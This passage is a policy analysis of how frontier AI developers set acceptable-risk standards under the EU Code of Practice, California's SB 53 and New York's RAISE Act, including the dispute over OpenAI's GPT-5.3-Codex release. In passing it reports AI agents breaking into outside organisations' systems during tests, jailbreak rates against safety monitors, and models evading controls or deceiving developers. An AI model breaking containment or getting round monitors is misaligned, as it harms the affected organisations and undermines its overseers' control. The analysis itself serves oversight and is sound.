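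This seems right, as long as nobody treats the result as a measurement. A company under commercial pressure may lean slightly towards optimism at every step. If it underestimates each of four inputs by a factor of three, the final estimate is 81 times too low, yet the error in any one input would be hard to prove. Publishing the inputs and letting outsiders estimate them separately would limit this.

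xAI's June framework commits the company to estimating "the probability and severity of harm" for each risk. That could be more useful than a MASK score, but xAI doesn't promise to publish the estimates, and it has set no public limit to compare them with.

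## The European code of practice: acceptance criteria that developers write themselves

When xAI removed the numbers from its framework in June 2026, it replaced them largely with phrases from the European General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to comply with the same Code. Developers of the most advanced models who sign up to the Code's safety rules must have an acceptance standard, but each developer writes its own.

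### From the AI Act to the Code

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", meaning large-scale risks specific to what such models can do. The Act doesn't specify how much mitigation is enough. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations.

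Independent experts drafted the Code, which the European Commission published on July 10, 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter deals with systemic risk. According to *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025), the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Companies that follow it get less paperwork and more legal certainty, while those that don't sign have to prove their compliance by other means.

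OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the Code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* reports that Meta refused to sign, claiming that the Code restricts innovation. Meta still has to obey the Act.

### Tiers, criteria and a decision

The chapter deals with acceptance in Commitment 4, which has two measures. Under Measure 4.1, in the text that the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces, a developer has to:

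1. define "systemic risk tiers" for each risk, which are mainly levels of model capability, much like capability thresholds. The tiers must be "measurable", and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them;
2. describe how it will use the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable;
3. justify how this use of the tiers "ensures" that the risks are acceptable;
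4. apply these criteria to the model with a safety margin.

Measure 4.2 lets the developer proceed with developing, selling or using the model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If the risks aren't acceptable, or the developer can foresee that they soon won't be, it must restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary", add safeguards and repeat the assessment before proceeding.

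A developer can use other criteria for a risk that tiers don't suit, unless it is one of the four risks the Code singles out: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

The Code requires the tiers to be measurable, but not the risk that remains after safeguards. A developer could define a tier as "answers 70% of expert questions about growing viruses" and still accept any model above it whose safeguards are "sufficient". The Code also requires an estimate of the probability and severity of each risk, but the estimate can be a word such as "moderate".

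The rule about an unreached tier may already matter for OpenAI. Its May *Frontier Governance Framework* has three tiers for cyberattacks. The third describes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, which is also how the Preparedness Framework describes a Critical model. OpenAI declared Astra Critical in September, so Astra has presumably reached the third tier, and OpenAI would need to add a fourth to comply with the Code. The *Frontier Governance Framework* also has no tiers for harmful manipulation, and OpenAI calls its approach to that risk "exploratory".

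OpenAI's full framework may fill both gaps. The May document is only the "publicly available summary" of it, and outsiders can't see the rest.

### A margin for three kinds of error

The Code is more specific about the safety margin than OpenAI or xAI. The margin must allow for the model becoming more capable after the assessment, tests underestimating its capabilities, and people bypassing or disabling the safeguards. The Code also suggests considering how accurate similar past assessments were. Anthropic had to revise its February assessment of known weapons after it discovered the gap in its classifiers, so a reviewer could reasonably ask it for a wider margin next time.

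The invented model from earlier shows how much a margin can matter. Its developer measures 0.1 expected deaths a year from the toxin attack and 0.5 from the hospital attack, which the safeguards don't address. Suppose later improvements could raise both risks by a factor of 1.5, weak testing could hide another factor of 2, and a new jailbreak could triple the risk that the safeguards hold down. In the worst case the total is

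$$0.1 \times 1.5 \times 2 \times 3 \;+\; 0.5 \times 1.5 \times 2 \;=\; 0.9 + 1.5 \;=\; 2.4$$

A developer with a ceiling of one death a year would accept the model at its measured 0.6 deaths a year but reject it with this margin included. If the margin covered only the new jailbreak, the total would be 0.8 and the developer would accept the model.

OpenAI's example of a margin concerns only capability, as does its practice of treating test results as a lower bound on what a model can do. The Code's margin also expressly covers the failure of safeguards. However, the Code doesn't specify how large the margin must be, only that it must be "appropriate".

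### What the Code leaves to developers

| Question about the standard | What Commitment 4 fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| What quantity does it limit? | Measurable capability tiers for the main risks, and a judgement of the overall risk | Whether the criteria also limit the probability or severity of harm |
| Compared with what? | Nothing | Whether to count absolute or marginal risk |
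| At what level? | Nothing | The whole choice, if the developer can justify it |
| Judged by whom? | The developer | Which of its staff decide, and whether outsiders have a say |
| What would contradict it? | Nothing, but a later measure requires the developer to list conditions that would undo its justification | Which conditions to list |

Because developers write their own acceptance criteria, two of them could assess the same hypothetical model, one with a ceiling of 1 expected death a year and the other with a ceiling of 0.1, and reach opposite decisions while both complying with the Code. The Code's main contribution is to require each developer to write down its criteria and defend them to a regulator.

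The Code's own security standard depends on which models are already public. A developer doesn't have to protect a model's weights if anyone can already download a more capable model. This is reasonable for theft, since a thief would gain little, but it means one company's open release can end another's security duties.

The drafters had a fair reason for not setting a level of acceptable risk. They recognised that the best ways of making models safe remain "an evolving challenge", and a figure chosen in 2025 might have been arbitrary. But companies must therefore make a value judgement on the public's behalf. The regulator can at least compare their criteria, which could help it set a common level later.

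### Shared sentences at OpenAI and xAI

The Code's influence is easiest to see in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect a month after OpenAI published its document. The two documents also share wording that is not in Commitment 4.

| Subject | OpenAI, May 2026 | xAI, June 2026 | Source in Commitment 4? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighing residual risk | "takes account of the scale and probability of harm" | "takes account of the scale and probability of harm" | No |
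| Weighing safeguards | "the sufficiency of implemented safeguards proportionate to the level of risk" | "the sufficiency of implemented safeguards proportionate to the level of risk" | No |
| Using the tiers | "review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" | "review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" | The idea, but not the words |
| Judging the evidence | "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence" | "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence" | No |
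| Proceeding | "Where the residual risk falls within acceptable levels" | "will only proceed with the development" | Yes, for xAI's words |

The overlap is too long to be chance, but it doesn't prove that xAI copied OpenAI, since both could have used the same template or advisers. METR (2025), for example, released a template framework into the public domain that draws mainly on the Code and has a section called "Risk acceptance determination". Google gave the same name to a stage in its April 2026 framework. Google and OpenAI were both using the word "acceptable" by April 2025, before the Code was final.

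The same sentence can also commit the two companies to different things. When OpenAI writes that it reviews its risk tiers, readers can find most of those tiers in the same document, but xAI's document doesn't set out any. The Code requires a framework to describe its risk tiers, so either xAI has given the regulator a fuller version or it hasn't met that requirement.

Small changes to the Code's wording can also loosen its requirements. Where the Code lists what a developer "will" do about an unacceptable risk, xAI lists what it "may" do, and leaves out withdrawing or recalling the model. Under the Code, developers must normally update the report on their most capable models every six months, but can skip this if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (roughly, what it can do, what it tends to do and what it has access to) haven't changed. OpenAI's version requires only that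 capabilities haven't "materially" changed. Under that wording, OpenAI could skip the update for a model that had become more inclined to deceive people but no more capable, which the Code's exemption wouldn't allow.

### What the regulator can see and do

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, sees much more than the public does. Signatories must give it their full framework within five business days of approving it. They must also give it a report on each model by the time the model goes on sale. The Office can allow a company acting in good faith another 15 business days if the company first sends its reasons for proceeding. Only national security law can justify redacting the report.

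Each report has to contain:

- a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins;
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold;
- an account of how the company decided to proceed and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision;
- a comparison of the risks with safeguards in place and with the model's full abilities drawn out;
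- the relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test.

This is most of what outsiders lacked when OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient. Developers must also assess their own compliance at least once a year, and record and explain every failure to follow their framework.

Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information and access to models. The details are in a regulation that took effect on August 10, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute as the *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The Commission can ask for the weights, the source code and every level of access that the company's employees have. It can also make the company switch off logging that would show what the evaluators did. When appointing outside experts, it has to consider whether they had a contract with any provider in at least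 the previous twelve months, which could count against evaluators who already work inside these companies.

The Commission can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion. The company gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, and the Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings if it has made a preliminary finding of an infringement and there is a risk of serious harm.

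The Office can learn of problems from others. It has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A panel of independent scientists can also issue a "qualified alert" about a model, and the Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act, according to Stieffatre's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*.

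### Could the Commission reject a developer's judgement?

The Commission has not yet tried to overrule an acceptance determination, so the answer depends on how one reads the texts.

A developer defending its decision to proceed would first cite Measure 4.2, which lets it proceed if the risks "are determined to be acceptable". The developer makes that determination, so its sincere opinion might seem enough, as it is under much of Google's rule. It could add that it followed a Code the Commission had endorsed, and that neither the Code nor the Act specifies a level of risk that it exceeded.

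The Commission could reply by citing other parts of the same commitment. The tiers and the margin must be "appropriate", and the developer must ensure that the risks "are and will remain acceptable", which concerns the risks themselves and not just the company's opinion of them. The Code also calls for every measure to be interpreted in light of its purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risks. And the Commission enforces the Act, while the Code is only a way of showing compliance with it.

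The Commission's reading seems stronger, but it would be much easier to use when a model fails the developer's own criterion. Suppose the developer of the invented model sets a ceiling of one death a year and reports an estimate of 0.6. If the Commission's testers find a jailbreak that raises the estimate to 1.5, the model fails that criterion, and the Commission doesn't have to say what level it would accept. If the developer had set the ceiling at ten, the model would still meet the criterion despite the jailbreak. To reject it, the Commission would have to argue that ten deaths a year is too many, without a European limit to cite.

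Because developers write their own acceptance criteria, they have a reason to make them loose, or so vague that no test result can contradict them. The duty to justify the criteria discourages this only if the AI Office is willing to reject a poor justification. The Office could start with defects it can identify without choosing an acceptable level of risk itself, such as a missing risk tier, a safety margin that ignores jailbreaks, or a justification that depends on a condition that no longer holds.

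Meta didn't sign the Code, so the Code doesn't require it to define tiers. But Meta also can't defend its "moderate or lower" standard by pointing to a process that the Commission endorsed.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026. Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties under Article 55. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about incidents in which their AI agents hacked outside organisations during tests. Citing Euronews, Constantin (2026) writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the Office found these documents insufficient and sent both companies requests.

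As of December 6, the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), which cites Bloomberg. The Commission itself said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

So far the inquiries appear to concern containment rather than acceptance criteria. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the first requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. The security questions include whether models run in environments they can't break out of. The Commission also wants to know whether the agents reached any organisations in the EU. A regulator can answer these questions more easily than it can judge whether a risk was acceptable, because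 a break-in leaves records.

It is harder to determine whether the Act applies, because it exempts research. Lawyers doubt that the Commission's powers cover incidents during testing, but Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. The answer will matter beyond these two companies, since Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a test, as Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*.

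The Code covers more than the exemption suggests, because its signatories agreed to manage risks throughout development. It also lists serious incidents and near misses as possible reasons to update a model's report. The AI Office could therefore ask OpenAI and Anthropic whether they still considered the risk of losing control of their models acceptable after the break-ins, and why.

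## California's law and the complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex

California also lets developers write their own acceptance standards but, unlike the European Code, doesn't make them justify those standards to a regulator. Under the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), a developer must publish a framework, follow it, and not mislead people about its risks or its compliance. The Act took effect in January 2026, and a month later a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking it.

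### What SB 53 requires

The main duties in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) apply to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than $10^{26}$ calculations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Each must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework on ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, and how the company reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively internally.

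The level of acceptable risk is not one of the ten topics. A developer has to describe how it approaches the adequacy of its safeguards, but saying that its executives use their judgement would arguably meet that requirement.

The Act also bans "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, about how the company manages it, and about whether the company follows its framework. A statement is exempt if it was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. The exemption covers only statements, so a company that honestly misreads its framework and skips a required test has still failed to comply.

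The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The definition excludes risks from information that people can already get from public sources other than AI models of this kind. A rival's careless release therefore can't remove a danger from the law's scope, whereas it could under the first version of Meta's framework.

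Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on its severity, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue, while the EU can fine up to 3%. Late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. An earlier California Assembly analysis describes a version of the bill that would have required yearly outside audits of compliance from 2030.

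Private groups can't collect this penalty, so Public Citizen and the others who sued AI developers in November 2026 need a different legal basis. SB 53 allows such cases because it preserves "rights or remedies under existing law". A company's framework could still be evidence in such a case, for instance if the company had advertised a safeguard it never built.

### Why vague wording costs less

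Suppose two developers each give outside testers three days with a new model. One had promised two weeks in its framework, and the other had promised "such outside testing as we consider appropriate". Both models got the same testing, but only the first developer has broken the law, and it could have avoided liability by promising less.

For the same reason, developers have an incentive to write "sufficiently minimize" or "acceptable level" rather than a number. xAI broke its cap on dishonesty about four months before SB 53 took effect. The same breach in February 2026 could have led to a penalty if xAI met the law's revenue threshold. xAI removed the cap in June, so it no longer runs that risk.

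SB 53 makes it harder for a developer to loosen its framework without the public knowing. A developer that makes a material change has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, though the Act doesn't require the justification to be a good one.

The ban on misleading statements might also encourage silence. A commenter on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argues that companies will find it safest not to talk about catastrophic risk at all. Large developers still have to publish a summary of their risk assessments with every new frontier model, but they could avoid the subject in interviews and blog posts, which are voluntary.

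There is a reasonable case for this design. Legislators, like the drafters of the European Code, avoided fixing a level of risk too early, and a company can hardly complain that its own promises are unworkable. But the design works best if companies want to make precise promises, and the penalties discourage precision.

### The ban that New York dropped

New York almost adopted a law that would have set the standard itself instead of leaving it to developers. The original RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), would have barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if this would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

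The final version of New York's law drops the restriction on deployment, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) repeals the original article and replaces it with duties much like California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to a law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

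| | California | New York, original | New York, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main limit on releasing a model | The developer's own framework | No "unreasonable risk of critical harm" | The developer's own framework |
| Who interprets the limit first | The developer | The developer, but with a standard it didn't write | The developer |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
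| Does the act let the Attorney General seek an order to stop a violation? | It mentions only penalties | Yes | It mentions only penalties |

The original act did not define "unreasonable". A court would probably have borrowed from negligence law, where one common test treats a company as careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

$$B < \Delta P \times L$$

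Here $B$ is the cost of the precaution, $\Delta P$ is how much it lowers the probability of harm, and $L$ is the size of the harm. Suppose a release carries a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 of an attack that kills 2,000 people, and a filter costing $500,000 a year would halve that chance. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, $L$ is $20 billion, $\Delta P$ is 1 in 20,000, and the filter is worth $1 million a year, twice its cost. Omitting it would look unreasonable whatever the developer had written in its framework, but under a self-written standard the developer could omit it and call the remaining risk acceptable.

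"Unreasonable" is as vague as "acceptable", and the two sides in a lawsuit would have disputed every number in that calculation. A developer that writes "acceptable" into its own framework can interpret the word in its own favor, and a critic then has to show that the developer broke a promise. Under the original ban, a judge would instead have made the final decision on what "unreasonable" meant, so a developer unsure of the limit would have had a reason to stay well below it. Developers could fairly object that they wouldn't know in advance which releases were legal.

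New York's final law may still produce somewhat more specific frameworks than California's. It requires developers to describe "in detail" how they "handle" each topic, while California's requires them to describe only how they "approach" it. New York's law also lets a new state office add reporting requirements.

### The clause that OpenAI called ambiguous

OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that chief executive Sam Altman called it the company's first model to hit "high" for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) was more cautious, stating that the company had no definitive proof that the model was High but couldn't rule this out and treated it as High.

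The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, then alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the allegation on February 10, along with OpenAI's reply that it was "confident" it had complied.

The dispute was about a table in version 2 of the framework. There, OpenAI requires safeguards "meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment" of a model with High cyber capability. That requirement doesn't mention autonomy. But one of the risk descriptions in the neighboring column begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". It concerns models that could get around OpenAI's own controls, such as its monitoring.

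OpenAI argued that it needed the misalignment safeguards only for a model with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy. It wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous, and promised to clarify its intended meaning in future versions.

OpenAI's reading has some support in the text. The safeguards are in a column headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", so each safeguard presumably addresses a risk in the next column. The only risk there that involves a model escaping OpenAI's controls is the one that depends on autonomy.

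Even so, the critics' reading fits the text better. The requirement has one stated condition, the scale of internal use, and OpenAI could easily have added a second. The framework also lists a lack of autonomous capability among the claims OpenAI can use to show that its misalignment safeguards are good enough, so it would be odd if the same fact also exempted OpenAI from having to show this. On the critics' reading, OpenAI could still have relied on the model's lack of autonomy, but it would have had to argue the point in a safeguards report.

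Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project argued that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

A court wouldn't have to accept OpenAI's account of what it had meant. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, and SB 53 calls for a liberal reading of its own provisions. But a framework isn't a contract, and a company facing a penalty could argue that it deserved clear notice of the rule, even though it had written the rule itself.

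If the requirement did apply, OpenAI would have had trouble meeting it through monitoring. It acknowledged in the system card that its internal monitoring was asynchronous, so it did not block harmful actions as they happened, and that such monitoring would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal use. The meaning of "large-scale" could also have been disputed, since the framework doesn't define it. But OpenAI was monitoring "all internal Codex usage" that ran through its standard tools, which suggests its staff used these models widely.

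### Did the model have long-range autonomy?

Even on OpenAI's reading, the company needed the safeguards if the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI defines this as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough for something like a major cyberattack. Its spokesperson said the model "did not demonstrate" this ability in proxy tests, and that internal experts agreed. OpenAI also admitted that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy.

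The system card contains evidence on both sides. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 80% of OpenAI's simulated network attacks, compared with 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex, and OpenAI described the results as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy". The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. But the model solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, the security company Irregular's test of multi-stage attacks.

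OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that out, but as lacking long-range autonomy because nobody had demonstrated that ability. If it had treated autonomy the same way as cybersecurity, it would have needed the safeguards on either reading of the framework.

Cybersecurity ability and long-range autonomy overlap. A model can be High in cybersecurity by automating attacks from start to finish against reasonably well-defended targets, and OpenAI couldn't rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this. Such a model would need little more to meet OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy.

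OpenAI's defense therefore relied heavily on what the model could not do. Apollo Research, which tested the model's ability to sabotage AI research, warned that the model's gains "may reduce confidence in safety arguments that rely primarily on inability". Apollo also found that the model rarely acted deceptively. That finding favors OpenAI, but a low rate of deception doesn't show a lack of ability.

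### A dispute about the trigger

The complaint concerned whether OpenAI needed misalignment safeguards at all. It didn't concern whether the safeguards OpenAI did have left an acceptable level of risk, although the system card contains plenty of material for that argument too. OpenAI judged the risk of misuse "sufficiently minimized" despite these results:

- In 1,375 hours of attacks on its main automated monitor, testers found 6 jailbreaks that worked on all six test prompts and 14 that worked on at least four.
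- The UK AI Security Institute needed about 10 hours to develop a universal jailbreak. With up to 200 tries, it succeeded on about 78% of a set of forbidden requests.
- On deliberately difficult examples, the monitor caught 77.8% of dangerous prompts and 88.8% of dangerous answers.

OpenAI replied that such jailbreaks are hard to find, that it also monitors accounts, and that it would fix the weaknesses. This may be right, but no result on that list could easily have shown a breach, because version 2 sets no limit on jailbreaks. If OpenAI had promised that no universal jailbreak would turn up in 100 hours of expert testing, the institute's result would have shown a breach.

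The Midas Project instead based its complaint on a requirement that either applied or didn't, so the complaint could succeed even if the missing safeguards would have reduced the risk very little. OpenAI's legal exposure depended more on how precisely it had worded each promise than on how much risk remained.

The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the law, but would not confirm or deny an investigation. The public would learn of a penalty case when the state filed it, but might not learn of a decision not to file one. Outsiders can't tell from the office's silence whether it rejected the complaint, is still investigating it, or never opened a case.

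### Which document does the law enforce now?

The same complaint might be harder to bring today. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI published in May, states that it is the company's framework under SB 53. Its sections on accepting risk rely on "acceptable levels" and do not separately require misalignment safeguards during large-scale internal use. If only this document is enforceable under SB 53, the clause behind the complaint no longer creates a legal duty.

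The Attorney General could dispute that. SB 53 defines a framework by its content, as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for catastrophic risks, and the Preparedness Framework also fits this definition. OpenAI writes that the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices". A false claim to have followed the Preparedness Framework could also count as a misleading statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk. Still, a company may be able to reduce its liability by keeping its precise promises in one document and naming a vaguer one as its legal framework.

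### What other evidence can outsiders get?

System cards supplied most of the evidence in the Codex dispute, including OpenAI's admissions about its monitoring and its tests of autonomy. If OpenAI had been less candid, its critics would have had much less evidence. A card can show what a company tested and how it explains its decision, but readers can't see what the company left out. OpenAI's account of its cyber safeguards, for example, summarized a longer internal report.

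SB 53 lets companies redact published documents to protect trade secrets and security, among other things. They have to keep the unredacted text for five years, so investigators could still obtain it. Large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The Codex complaint was about those risks, but the summaries are confidential.

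**Whistleblowers** could reveal what the cards omit, such as a warning from OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group that executives overruled. SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they have reasonable cause to believe that their company has violated the Act or poses a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. An employee can report a serious danger even if the company has followed its framework. This protection partly makes up for vague standards, though a danger alone doesn't make the company liable for a penalty.

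The Act protects these employees when they report to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but it doesn't mention reports to journalists or outside evaluators. Late amendments removed contractors from the protections. The state can keep the reports secret, and from 2027 the Attorney General will publish only anonymized summaries. A whistleblower might therefore help the state prove a breach without the public learning what the remaining risk was.

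Incidents can show that a safeguard failed, but most of those that developers must report under SB 53 involve death, injury or other harm from a catastrophic risk. The main exception is when a model, outside a test designed to provoke this, deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that raises catastrophic risk. The law's disclosure and enforcement rules did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, and OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily.

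State attorneys general relied on other laws, writing in the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), dated August 4, that OpenAI may have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes, among others. That argument didn't require them to interpret an acceptance standard. A break-in is strong evidence that containment failed, but it doesn't show how likely a catastrophe is or whether the company had honestly judged the risk acceptable beforehand.

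Outside graders, such as the Future of Life Institute with its index, can compare what companies publish. Their criticism of vague frameworks puts some pressure on companies to be precise, which SB 53's penalties don't do. But graders who work mainly from public documents can't measure residual risk. They could give a developer credit for a clear numerical limit that is far too high, and mark down another that has better safeguards but describes them vaguely. METR's reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports are more informative about the risk itself because some of METR's reviewers saw non-public evidence.
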